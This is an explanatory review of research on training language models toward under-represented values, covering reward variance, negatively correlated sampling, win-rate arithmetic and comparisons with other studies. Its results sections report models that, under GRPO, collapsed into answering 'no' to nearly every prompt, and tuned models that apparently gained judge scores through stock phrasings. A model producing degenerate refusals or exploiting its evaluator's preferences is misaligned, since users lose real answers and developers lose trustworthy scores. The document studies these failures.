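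A reward model trained only on comparisons between secular answers cannot reliably score a religious one, so the language model may write a religious condolence during training and receive no reward for it. Song and colleagues' guarantee for online reinforcement learning assumes a reward model that is accurate on the original model's answers. They also improved DPO by adding unlabeled answers from the current model. In a summarization test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, this reduced the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 and raised the win rate from 42% to 46%. The added answers kept the model closer to its starting point but provided no information about new preferences.

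A judge model or a person who can recognize the target value removes this obstacle, but the answers still have to differ. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that, with exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance in reward across the answers a model is likely to write. This applies to values the model rarely expresses as well as those it never expresses. If traditional answers score 1 and all others 0, the variance is 0.25 when half the answers are traditional, 0.038 when 4% are, and 0.001 when one in a thousand is. The minimum time is then about 1.9 times as long at 4% as at half, and 6.3 times as long at one in a thousand. The theorem alone doesn't rule out learning from answers this rare, but training can take much longer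 than the minimum.

Experiments by Razin and colleagues give stronger evidence that variance matters. They trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models and with a version of the true reward that ranked every pair correctly but kept the scores close together. This perfectly accurate reward improved the model more slowly than less accurate rewards with more variance. Across the rewards they tried, variance had a 0.98 correlation with how much the training reward increased after one pass through the data. They also prove, for simplified models with a separate parameter for each answer, that a reward can work well for one model and hardly at all for another that almost never writes the answers the reward scores highly. A judge that recognizes religious condolences perfectly may therefore be of little use for training a model that doesn't write them.

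Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask how many answers a developer must draw in total. Their main measure, the coverage coefficient, is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the best KL-penalized model to its probability under the original model. It is roughly the number of draws needed to find a good answer by chance, and it differs from the coverage of candidate sets. They prove a lower bound for a simple class of models, comparable to a network in which training changes only the last layer. In the hardest cases, any method needs about as many draws as the coverage coefficient, up to a limit that grows exponentially as β shrinks, unless it obtains scores for a sizable fraction of all possible answers.

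If the original model expresses a value in 4% of its answers, the coefficient for traditional answers is at most about 25, so the theorem is not a serious obstacle. If it expresses the value in one answer in a million, the coefficient could be close to a million, and waiting for such an answer to appear would be hopeless. The KL penalty can hide this difficulty. With β at 1 and scores at most two points apart, the coefficient can't exceed about 7.4, but only because the best KL-penalized model stays close to the original. Reaching that optimum counts as success in the theory, even if religious condolences are still rare. For the optimum to express the value half the time, the value's score advantage divided by β must be about 3.2 when the value starts at 4%, and about 6.9 when it starts at one in a thousand.

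Most online methods explore passively, learning from whatever the current model writes. Foster and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Xie and colleagues that online DPO can need as many judgments as the coverage coefficient, up to a similar limit. Active methods search for informative answers and can need far fewer judgments. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs from the original model but requests scores only for pairs that differ in a way earlier ones did not. It needs more draws as the coverage coefficient grows, but not more scores. For a developer, that would mean having the model generate hundreds of condolences and showing people only a few that differ.

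Online training is also less dependable in practice than the theory suggests. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B with many variants of online reinforcement learning and got win rates over the original model from 34% to 70%, with no variant consistently best. Training with direct access to the judge that scored the results didn't reliably help. They attribute the poor runs mainly to the difficulty of optimization, since runs that reduced their training loss more tended to have higher win rates.

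Online training is thus a plausible remedy for a value that a model expresses a few percent of the time on most prompts, if a reliable judge scores the new answers. It is a poor remedy for prompts where the value almost never appears. However, Foster and colleagues' lower bound comes from a case with a single fixed prompt, and a developer can change the prompt. For example, adding an instruction to write a religious condolence can make an answer that was one in a million the most likely one.

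## Generating candidate answers that differ in values

A developer who wants a religious condolence among the candidates can sample until one appears or write a prompt that makes one likely. Raising the temperature and sampling from several models are both versions of the first approach. They take little effort and don't require anyone to decide which values to include. But Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain in coverage from temperatures up to 1, and their 21 models all leaned toward the same values in English.

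Like temperature, top-k and top-p sampling, which discard unlikely next words, act only on the choice of the next word, as *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) explains. This is a weakness because whether an answer is religious or secular depends on the whole answer.

### One prompt for several values

Zhang and colleagues instead propose negatively correlated (NC) sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a candidate set makes another of the same kind less likely. To implement it, they give the model the user's message along with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and a rule for marking where each response starts. The instruction doesn't mention religion, security or any other particular value.

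The negative correlation comes from writing the four answers in one pass. A language model chooses each word in light of all the text before it. In temperature sampling, every answer starts from the user's message x alone, so the probability of a set is P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x) · P(y₃ | x) · P(y₄ | x). In joint generation, x also includes the instruction, and the probability is

P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · P(y₄ | x, y₁, y₂, y₃).

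When a model generates answers jointly and the first is a secular condolence, a second secular one fits the request for diverse values less well, so it becomes less likely and a religious condolence becomes more likely. Suppose the chance of a religious condolence, if none has appeared yet, is 5% for the first answer, 15% for the second and 30% for each of the last two. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.95 · 0.85 · 0.70 · 0.70, or 60%, compared with 19% for four independent draws at 5% each. Joint generation doesn't guarantee this effect, because a model can also copy the pattern of its earlier answers.

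Zhang and colleagues compare the idea to a determinantal point process, a probability model for choosing varied sets. Each pair of items has a similarity s between 0 and 1, and the probability of choosing a set is proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two items, the determinant is 1 − s². Two secular condolences with a similarity of 0.9 have a determinant of 0.19, while a secular and a religious one with a similarity of 0.3 have a determinant of 0.91, so the mixed pair is almost five times as likely to be chosen. If the model also includes the items' qualities, a and b, the determinant becomes a²b²(1 − s²), so being different does little to raise a useless answer's chance of being chosen.

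The prompt doesn't make the model compute a determinant, so a developer can't set how strongly similar answers repel each other or define what counts as similar. Both depend on how the model interprets "diverse values." A true determinantal process would give the developer that control, but it can only choose among existing answers, so it would need a large pool that includes at least one religious condolence.

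### How far coverage rose, and why

On the everyday prompts from the audit, NC sampling raised mean coverage from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values. Zhang and colleagues report that this did not reduce coverage of secular-rational or self-expression values. Still, 40% of the sets had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival answer.

Negative correlation can explain only part of the increase. If the instruction had left the share of traditional answers to each prompt at q and only spread them more evenly across the sets, coverage would be at most 4q, or 100% once q reaches 25%. Independent draws give a coverage of 1 − (1 − q)⁴. The gain from spreading is largest at q = 25%, where coverage rises from 68% to 100%, a factor of 1.46. Spreading alone could therefore have raised coverage to no more than 22% for traditional values and 44% for survival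 values, however much the prompts differ.

The rest of the gain must come from the model writing traditional answers more often. At 60% coverage, at least 15% of all answers are traditional, compared with about 4% under temperature sampling if the prompts were alike. So a developer might get much of the benefit by asking four separate times for an answer with less common values. Comparing the two procedures would show how much joint generation contributes.

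The figures also depend on the GPT-4o judge, which compared each answer with a balanced one. The judge can't often have mistaken secular answers for traditional ones under temperature sampling, or coverage there would have been well above 15%. But answers from NC sampling may be closer to the balanced answer, where mistakes are more likely. An answer that is only slightly traditional also counts as full coverage, although it would teach a model little.

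### Two candidate sets for the same message

Among the examples that Zhang and colleagues print are GPT-4o's answers to a user who is procrastinating and wants to chat. In paraphrase, the two sets are:

| Temperature sampling | NC sampling |
|---|---|
| Of course. Are you putting off something in particular, or do you just want to talk? | Yes. Putting things off can mean that you need a rest or some company. |
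| Of course. What are you thinking about, or avoiding? | Yes, but we could use the time to talk through the task and make a plan. |
| Of course. It happens to everyone. What would you like to talk about? | It happens, but try the task for five minutes, because a chat may be one more delay. |
| Of course. Talking about the task might help you tackle it. | Yes. There is more to life than getting things done, and an unhurried talk is worth having. |

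A person's choice from the left column reveals almost nothing about their values. Someone who puts work first and someone who values rest would probably pick different answers from the right column. This difference doesn't fit neatly on either Inglehart-Welzel axis, and Zhang and colleagues say that many NC sets vary in such ways. The coverage figures don't measure that part of the benefit.

The same example also shows the method's limits. Six models produced NC sets for this message, and none of their answers appeals to religion or family. Qwen2.5-72B's four answers express much the same attitude in different words, since all of them agree to chat and treat the break as harmless or good.

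### Other samplers and what they were tested on

In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues distinguish two ways of making candidates depend on each other. In enumeration, the model writes all the candidates in one pass, as in NC sampling. In iterative sampling, it writes them one at a time, conditioning each on the earlier ones. A developer using iterative sampling could check each answer before requesting the next, and add a note such as "none of these mentions faith" to the request. The study compares the methods on quality, efficiency, and variety of wording and reasoning, but not on variety of values.

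In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind NC sampling, ask a model for five responses and the probability of each. One version asks for responses from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10. They argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, while a model asked for a distribution gives something close to the range it learned before preference tuning. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states, the stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large body of training text. In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct requests.

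However, a sample that reproduces a distribution may not cover all of it. If 10% of the condolences in the training text were religious, a faithful sample of five would include at least one religious condolence only 41% of the time. The tail version might include one more often, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues didn't measure which values the answers expressed when they tested the method on creative writing, simulated dialogue, open-ended questions and synthetic data.

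The stated probabilities may not be necessary either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request to list every answer, using simple questions that have many answers. With up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possibilities with GPT-4o and 92.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6% and 89.3%. Much of the gap seems to come from where the instruction was placed. Verbalized sampling put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, and the plain request's coverage also fell, to 76.3% and 83.0%, when it was put there. Zhang and colleagues put their NC instruction in the system prompt when they collected human preferences, so moving it would be an easy experiment.

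Stratified sampling divides the possible answers into groups and draws from each. *SimpleStrat* gives the example of a model that chose "rock" in 99 of 100 games of rock-paper-scissors. Its version of stratified sampling increased coverage up to fivefold on questions with several correct answers. *Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* proposes Recoding-Decoding, a decoding method that directs a model toward meaningful ideas far from its usual answers. Diverse preference optimization, by Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), instead changes the choice of training pairs, favoring answers that are both good and rare. Zhang and colleagues cite it as a technique that could be adapted to values, but they did not try it. The published tests of these alternatives therefore don't show whether any of them would be better than the NC instruction at generating answers that differ in values.

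*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) offers more general evidence against simple remedies, finding that changes to sampling or prompting were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and computer code. These tasks differ from everyday advice, and a prompt that changes a reviewer's tone may not elicit different values. The result is also compatible with the NC figures, since a method can quadruple coverage and still leave two in five sets without a traditional answer.

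### Naming the value, translating, or asking people

The developer can also ask for a value by name, as Zhang and colleagues did to get the labeled answers for their survey. They requested four answers for each of their four dimensions on all 60 prompts, about 960 in total, and kept the sets whose answers were most distinct and seemed equally plausible. Naming the value is the most direct way to fill a known gap, and the labels make the results easy to analyze.

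Labeling an answer with a value doesn't ensure that the answer expresses it, as the cheerful "survival" post about Argentina showed. Selecting answers by hand removed many weaker ones, but doing this for thousands of prompts would take a lot of work. A prompt that names two poles will produce only answers at those poles or between them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest translating answers from other languages, though they have not tried it. This could supply variety without naming any values, but it would help only with models and languages where values shift, as they did for some models in Hindi. If the translated answers were also plainer than the other candidates, people might choose between them on style.

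Members of the population can write the answers themselves. Zhang and colleagues tried this in the preliminary study that led them to the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. They ran it on Remesh, a platform where participants write free-form replies and vote on each other's. The roughly 200 participants in each country judged sets of prepared answers to ten prompts, and anyone who found none suitable could describe a better one. For four more prompts, everyone wrote the answer they would have liked to receive.

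The researchers then coded the values in each written answer, recording whether they fitted one of the four dimensions or something else. The samples were small and unrepresentative, with only 14 prompts per person. The researchers also concede that they could have missed a value that neither the prepared answers nor the participants expressed. They used the written answers to choose dimensions, not as candidates for training, so the study shows that people can supply such answers but not how well a model learns from them.

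Users' complaints are a cheaper source of human input. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses answers that annoyed real users as the rejected ones, out of concern that a model's own chosen and rejected answers grow too similar over repeated training. In its main data set of 88,920 conversations, about 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. The model uses the complaint to write a new answer, which becomes the chosen one. For example, a mourner who replies that they had hoped for a prayer would reveal which value was missing. But complaints can concern any fault in an answer, nobody confirms that the user would have liked the new one, and the tests covered general performance rather than values.

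### What the model must already know

Every method that relies on prompts assumes that the model knows the relevant values but doesn't express them by default. Zhang and colleagues say this of the values they studied, and the rise in coverage supports their claim, since the instruction changed the answers without any training.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues offer an explanation of how a model could know a value and yet seldom express it. They propose that people who compare answers favor typical text, so that an answer's score is its real usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the model before preference training. Substituting this score into the formula for the best KL-penalized model raises the original probabilities to the power

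γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose a religious and a secular condolence are equally useful and start with probabilities of 10% and 90%. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the religious one falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or 1.2%, even if nobody dislikes it. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with another, using 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so the apparent preference for typical answers may partly be a preference for better writing. If the bias is real, it also affects choices among varied candidates, and people may pass over an answer that expresses their values because it sounds unfamiliar.

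The assumption is much less safe for populations that appear little in the training data, such as a small religious community or a people whose traditions are mainly oral. Much of what does appear may be written by outsiders. A model asked for their perspective will probably still produce fluent text, perhaps by borrowing from a better-documented neighboring group. A judge model trained on similar text could accept the result, so measured coverage might look high. The NC experiments don't test this case, because they concern broad values and the audit covered only English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

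A developer can test the assumption by asking the model for answers that reflect the value, naming it explicitly, and showing them to members of the population. If the answers are ones the members would want, prompting can supply the candidates. If not, drawing more samples or rewording the request for diversity will probably repeat the mistake, and members will have to write or correct the answers.

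### How varied candidates go wrong

Caricature is the most obvious danger. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) warn against replacing human participants with language models because the models misportray identity groups and flatten them, making their members seem more alike than they are. Their concern is with simulated survey respondents, but a candidate written "as a devout Catholic" is open to the same objection. Signs of caricature include a group's supposed answers repeating one theme across unrelated prompts, or people with traditional values rejecting an answer that a judge labeled traditional. A judge that selects only for the stronger expression of a value will tend to reward caricature.

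NC sampling produced a mild form of this. One of Llama's answers to the procrastinating user begins by saying that the speaker values productivity. Such labels can remain after training: a model tuned on NC candidates toward secular-rational values opened an answer about organic food with "From a Scientific Standpoint". Zhang and colleagues therefore banned openings like "As a X" in Community Alignment, their data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, and required each answer to make sense without the others. An answer without such an opening can still be a stereotype.

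Some unusual answers are simply bad. Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, trained a model on its own solutions to math problems. They chose the solutions one by one, always adding the one that made the selection most diverse. This could lower accuracy, which they attribute to poor outliers, so they first removed extreme outliers with Isolation Forest, an algorithm that flags items that a few random splits separate from the rest. On grade-school problems with 50 solutions each, their full method raised a score for distinct word sequences from 0.309 to 0.448, while accuracy stayed at about 72%.

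Copying this filter would be risky for values, because in a pool of 49 secular condolences and one religious one, the religious one is the likely outlier. Qin and colleagues could check every solution against a known result, but condolences have no single correct answer to check against. It would be safer to judge relevance, accuracy and fluency directly, however unusual an answer is. Another sign of poor quality is that people who say they hold a value keep choosing the model's ordinary answer over the one meant for them. This can be checked in Community Alignment using the first turn of each conversation, where the set consists of three NC answers and one default answer.

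Candidates can also differ only in wording, as in Qwen's four ways of agreeing to chat. Diversity measures based on wording will then rise even though the candidates cover no more values. Asking a few readers to sort the unlabeled candidates by what each treats as important would reveal the problem.

The hardest gap to notice is a value that the designer didn't think of and the model didn't include. Four answers may differ clearly on work and leisure, yet all lack the reminder of obligations to others that some people would want. Scores on the chosen axes won't reveal the omission. Developers can check for such gaps in any comparison task by inviting people to describe a better answer, as the Remesh study did. If many people reject all four candidates and write similar alternatives, the next prompt should request the value those alternatives share.

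## Training on diverse and on similar candidates: the measured difference

Higher coverage matters only if training on the candidates changes a model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on three kinds of candidate set for the same prompts. The prompts came from PRISM, a 2024 data set of conversations between about 1,500 people and language models, mainly about values, so bland topics could not explain a failure of training. They used the first message of each conversation, with 5,463 messages for training and 608 for testing.

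### The same prompts with three sources of candidates

For the first source, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote four independent answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1. The second source was PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models at the same temperature (an older group than the 21 models in the audit). For the third, the same Llama model wrote four answers together under the NC instruction.

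The researchers replaced the choices of PRISM's participants with GPT-4o's. For each target value (traditional, secular-rational, survival and self-expression), GPT-4o picked the answer in each set that best expressed it. It compared the answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and could declare a tie if the two expressed the value equally or the value was irrelevant. A pair also counted as a tie if the verdicts in the two orders conflicted. An answer received one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and the one with the most points became the chosen answer. If all four answers tied, the choice was arbitrary.

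The researchers tried SFT, DPO, GRPO, and prompt steering on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. DPO and GRPO both started from the SFT model, so their results include whatever SFT had already achieved. DPO had about 14,750 comparisons for each target value after a tenth of the training prompts were held back for validation. Prompt steering involves no training. The original model receives ten random training prompts with their chosen answers, and an instruction to fit its reply to the user who preferred those answers.

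The same judge then compared each steered model's answers to the test prompts with the original model's. Each cell in the table below gives the win rate for the 8B model first, then for the 70B model.

| Target value | Method | One model | 21 models | One model, NC sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Prompt steering | 0.490 / 0.505 | 0.511 / 0.516 | 0.525 / 0.585 |
| | SFT | 0.495 / 0.502 | 0.563 / 0.541 | 0.696 / 0.708 |
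| | DPO | 0.489 / 0.498 | 0.563 / 0.529 | 0.812 / 0.816 |
| | GRPO | 0.512 / 0.616 | 0.583 / 0.589 | 0.827 / 0.794 |
| Survival | Prompt steering | 0.401 / 0.433 | 0.494 / 0.523 | 0.428 / 0.530 |
| | SFT | 0.469 / 0.522 | 0.614 / 0.600 | 0.739 / 0.784 |
| | DPO | 0.509 / 0.581 | 0.616 / 0.600 | 0.808 / 0.852 |
| | GRPO | 0.492 / 0.573 | 0.650 / 0.622 | 0.796 / 0.884 |
| Secular-rational | Prompt steering | 0.503 / 0.502 | 0.502 / 0.504 | 0.538 / 0.562 |
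| | SFT | 0.513 / 0.497 | 0.499 / 0.506 | 0.570 / 0.553 |
| | DPO | 0.528 / 0.510 | 0.527 / 0.519 | 0.701 / 0.640 |
| | GRPO | 0.519 / 0.486 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.644 / 0.546 |
| Self-expression | Prompt steering | 0.609 / 0.577 | 0.545 / 0.562 | 0.770 / 0.862 |
| | SFT | 0.568 / 0.512 | 0.523 / 0.536 | 0.771 / 0.703 |
| | DPO | 0.676 / 0.590 | 0.632 / 0.615 | 0.958 / 0.871 |
| | GRPO | 0.570 / 0.433 | 0.538 / 0.501 | 0.877 / 0.637 |

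NC sampling gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. Over the 24 combinations that involve training, the unweighted average win rate was 0.53 for one model, 0.56 for 21 models and 0.75 for NC sampling. When DPO was used to steer the 70B model toward traditional values, the win rates were 0.498, 0.529 and 0.816 respectively. For survival values, they were 0.581, 0.600 and 0.852. Adding 20 more models therefore raised the win rate much less than changing the instruction given to one model.

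The comparison between the first and third sources is cleaner because the same model wrote both sets of answers. PRISM's original answers also differ in that they were limited to 256 tokens (word fragments) and written under PRISM's own system prompt. When Zhang and colleagues tested models trained on these answers, they applied the same limit and system prompt to both sides, so the win rates in the middle column are measured against terser answers.

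### How to read a win rate

A win rate of 0.708 sounds as if the tuned model gave the more traditional answer 71% of the time. But ties count as half, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many there were. We can estimate the number from their standard errors. A win or a loss is 0.5 away from the midpoint of 0.5, and a tie is exactly on it. If all n test prompts counted, then

share of wins + share of losses = 4 · [n · SE² + (win rate − 0.5)²],

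where SE is the standard error. The share of wins minus the share of losses is 2 · win rate − 1.

The 0.708 comes from SFT on NC candidates, with the 70B model and traditional values as the target (standard error 0.010, n = 608). The first formula gives 42% for wins plus losses, and the second gives 42% for wins minus losses. The tuned model was therefore more traditional on about 42% of prompts, tied on 58%, and lost on almost none (at most about 1%, allowing for rounding in the published standard error).

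With candidates from one model without NC sampling, the same setup had a win rate of 0.502 (standard error 0.003) on traditional values. That implies about 98% ties, so the judge found little difference between the trained model and the original.

A result near 0.5 can also occur when many answers change, because shifts toward and away from the target values largely cancel out. Prompt steering the 70B model toward survival values with NC examples gave 0.530, with a standard error of 0.014. By the same arithmetic, the model's answers moved closer to survival values on 27% of prompts and further from them on 21%.

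These estimates account only for variation among test prompts. A second training run on the same data could give a different result, and Zhang and colleagues report a single win rate for each setting. They advise readers not to make much of small differences. The gap for DPO on traditional values is far too large for this to be a concern, but variation between training runs could explain the gap between 0.500 and 0.546 for GRPO on secular-rational values.

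### Results that the summary smooths over

Zhang and colleagues summarize the fine-tuning results as a jump from near chance to around 70–90%. Six of the 24 training results with NC candidates fall clearly below that range. Five of these are for secular-rational values, where the 70B model reached only 0.553 with SFT and 0.546 with GRPO.

The original model's secular lean may have left it little room to move, but can't fully explain the result, because the model also leaned toward self-expression, and steering it further that way produced the highest win rate in the table (0.958). The axis was also relevant to many of the prompts, since the 70B model that DPO steered toward traditional values won about 64% of its comparisons, which means the judge could tell answers apart on this axis for at least that share of prompts. Perhaps the judge can't see a secular answer as much more secular, whereas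 it is usually possible to add another sentence about autonomy or diversity.

Training on similar candidates sometimes gave results better than near chance. GRPO with the 21 models' answers reached 0.650 and 0.622 for survival values. DPO on the 8B model reached 0.676 for self-expression values using answers from one model at ordinary temperature. These results fit the earlier calculation that a model can learn a weight from a small share of informative sets, if there are enough of them.

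Some of these scores, however, may come from a drift unrelated to the labels. One check is to compare a model trained toward survival with one trained toward self-expression. For both, the judge picks the more self-expressive answer, and the other answer counts as closer to survival. If the labels made no difference, both models would change in the same way, and their win rates would add up to 1. Any excess over 1 shows how much the labels mattered.

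For GRPO on the 70B model with one model's candidates, the two win rates are 0.573 and 0.433, which sum to 1.006. The model moved slightly toward survival values whichever pole it was trained toward, so the 0.573 is not evidence of steering. With candidates from 21 models, the sum is 1.123 for the 70B model and 1.188 for the 8B model, so some of that partial success is real. For DPO on the 70B model, the sums are 1.171 with one model, 1.215 with 21 models and 1.723 with NC sampling. On the traditional to secular-rational axis, the same three sums are 1.008, 1.048 and 1.456.

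The check also helps explain the one case in which NC sampling did not come first. When the researchers steered the 8B model toward survival values by prompt, NC examples gave a win rate of 0.428, against 0.494 for examples from 21 models. Both are below 0.5, so the examples moved the model away from the target. But NC examples of self-expression gave 0.770, so the two NC win rates sum to 1.198, compared with 1.039 for the 21 models. The 8B model therefore learned more about the value from the NC examples, but something else in the setup pushed it toward self-expression, and ten examples were not enough to overcome this.

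The instruction to personalize the reply may be responsible. With one model's candidates, the sum was 1.010 for both sizes of model, and both models moved toward self-expression whichever examples they saw. Ten examples in a prompt are therefore not a reliable way to get survival values from an 8B model. But for self-expression values, ten NC examples took the 70B model to 0.862 without any training, almost as far as DPO did (0.871).

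### Models that counted or answered "no"

Several training runs produced unusable models before the researchers adjusted the settings. When they used DPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 to steer the 70B model toward self-expression values, the model began to end its answers by counting (1, 2, 3 and so on) or repeating itself. They raised β to 0.2 for that target and kept it at 0.05 for the others.

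GRPO was more prone to collapse than SFT or DPO. Models trained toward traditional or survival values on either kind of temperature-sampled candidates tended to collapse into refusals. At low penalties, models trained on the 21 models' answers replied "no" to almost every statement. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's search for new answers, whereas SFT and DPO reweight known ones. They also note that the PRISM answers were already short.

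Training scored each new answer against a random candidate, which may help explain why similar candidates made the problem worse. Suppose that a bare "no" looks more traditional than a secular answer but less traditional than one that invokes faith. If all four candidates are secular, "no" and a religious answer both win every time, so training does not favor the religious one. If one of the four candidates is religious, "no" wins three times in four and scores 0.75 on average. A religious answer beats the same three and ties with the fourth, averaging 0.875, so training favors a proper answer over a bare "no". Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

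To prevent collapses, the experiments used a separate KL penalty for each combination of model, value and candidate source. In four of the eight combinations of model and value, the penalty was four to eight times stronger for one model's ordinary candidates than for its NC candidates. This complicates the GRPO comparison, because a stronger penalty tends to lower the win rate regardless of the candidates.

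In the other four combinations, the penalties were equal:

| Model and target value | β | One model | One model, NC sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, traditional | 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.827 |
| 70B, traditional | 0.05 | 0.616 | 0.794 |
| 70B, self-expression | 0.4 | 0.433 | 0.637 |
| 70B, secular-rational | 0.4 | 0.486 | 0.546 |

NC sampling was ahead in all four comparisons, although the last gap is small. The 0.616 is the best result for traditional values without varied candidates, and it came from the model with the weakest penalty of any trained on ordinary candidates. By the arithmetic above, that model won on about 24% of prompts, compared with 59% for the NC version. So GRPO can probably find some traditional answers by itself if the penalty is weak enough. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report how many refusals remained, so some of the 24% may be refusals.

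The unequal KL penalties affect only the GRPO comparison. SFT has no KL penalty, and the reported DPO penalties depend on the model and the target value, not on where the candidates came from. SFT and DPO therefore provide more reliable evidence for training on varied candidates than GRPO does.

A collapsed model could also have scored well. If the judge rates "no" as more traditional than a balanced paragraph, a model that always answers "no" will score higher than the original on traditional values. The researchers had to read the answers to detect the collapse.

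### One judge for labels and scores

The most serious objection to the experiment is that GPT-4o both labeled the training data and scored the results. If GPT-4o is biased toward certain phrases, training will teach the model to use them, and GPT-4o will then give it higher scores for doing so.

On 120 comparisons that the researchers labeled by hand, the judge's accuracy was 85.8% on the traditional to secular-rational axis and 78.3% on the survival to self-expression axis, with half credit when it confused a tie with a win. So on the second axis, a sizable share of the training labels differed from human judgments. The final scores probably contain many of the same errors.

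Zhang and colleagues reply that they deliberately used the same judge to label the training data and score the models, since a model could learn even an imperfect judge's preferences. This is a good defense of the negative result. The shared judge gave the models trained on ordinary candidates an advantage, yet most barely changed. Labels from people would have been noisier and harder to learn from.

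The reply defends the positive result less well, because a win rate of 0.816 shows only that the model learned what GPT-4o classifies as traditional. That may differ from what people with traditional values would like to read.

The sample answers give some reason for concern. When asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, the 8B model trained with DPO on one model's ordinary candidates listed many arguments on each side. After DPO on NC candidates toward secular-rational values, it called the superiority of organic food a myth and defended genetic modification throughout. Many people with secular-rational values would prefer the first answer. The 70B model, steered toward the same values with ten NC examples, wrote about power dynamics, low-income communities and social justice. These topics are closer to self-expression values, if they belong on either axis.

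Several of the tuned models also opened answers with phrases like "From a scientific perspective", which make the answers easy to judge. Zhang and colleagues later banned such openings. Rescoring the answers without these phrases would show how much of the gain depends on them.

Style alone can't account for the main result, because every model trained with NC candidates gained at both poles of both axes. NC candidates tend to be short and to argue one view, and a model that learns this format may look different to the judge. But if the format itself looked more self-expressive, it would have lowered the win rate for survival values.

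### A second test, with pairs that take opposite sides

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied the closely related question of how much the gap in values between chosen and rejected answers affects what a model learns. They used different models and a different measure of values.

The researchers measured values as stances on 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and climate action. Their 550 test questions also came from PRISM. A model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases.

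The researchers first trained models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used preference data sets. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. The researchers then built pairs with opposing stances. For each of 9,453 prompts, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one answer as someone who strongly supports a position and another as someone who strongly opposes it. In one version of the data, the supporting answer was always the chosen one, and in the other it was always the rejected one.

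The paper compares DPO with two other methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model and a KL penalty. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) resembles DPO but doesn't refer to the original model, and its training signal fades once the chosen answer is ahead by a set margin. The table shows changes in percentage points for abortion, immigration and climate action, in that order. The last two columns are for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, and the first appears to be too.

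| Method | UltraFeedback: change in support | Supporting answers chosen: change in support | Opposing answers chosen: change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +7, +2, +1 | +84, +53, +44 | +90, +46, +57 |
| SimPO | +11, +18, +27 | +43, +15, +24 | 0, +2, +2 |
| PPO | +5, +11, +20 | −1, 0, +5 | +1, +8, +4 |

On these topics, DPO with ordinary pairs moved no stance by more than 13 points, while DPO with opposed pairs raised the chosen stance by 44 to 90 points. The model did not write these candidates, and it rarely opposed abortion before DPO, so answers from other sources can teach a model a stance it seldom takes.

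Bhatia and colleagues conclude more broadly that standard data sets change values little or not at all, and that preference training can reshape values when the gap between candidates is wide. Their figures support this less well for the other two methods, SimPO and PPO. SimPO increased support for climate action by 27 points on UltraFeedback and by 24 points on the opposed pairs. PPO shifted the model's stance more on UltraFeedback than on the pairs that favored support.

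PPO had a larger effect in a model whose earlier SFT had used the synthetic data set Alpaca. There it raised opposition by 37 points on immigration and 54 on economic and social policy, more than DPO did. The paper reports these same changes for both a Llama and a Qwen model, so the numbers can belong to only one of them. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's usually small effect to its KL penalty, and a smaller penalty did allow larger shifts. But they also trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times higher than that of PPO or SimPO. The learning rate controls the size of each training step, so it may explain much of the difference between methods.

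This experiment is less tightly controlled than the one by Zhang and colleagues, because the opposed pairs differ from UltraFeedback in their topics, in who wrote the answers and in what the labels reward, as well as in the value gap. But it avoids the problem of the shared judge, since the labels came from the instructions given to Qwen and GPT-4o only scored the results. The DPO result therefore makes it much less likely that the gains with NC candidates came only from one judge's bias affecting both the labels and the scores.

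Bhatia and colleagues also found that SFT before preference training had a large and early effect on values. One Llama model became much more neutral on immigration within the first tenth of its SFT on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In that dataset, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. These findings fit the strong SFT results with NC candidates and suggest that developers should check the values in any SFT data before paying for comparisons.

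### Every label favored the same value

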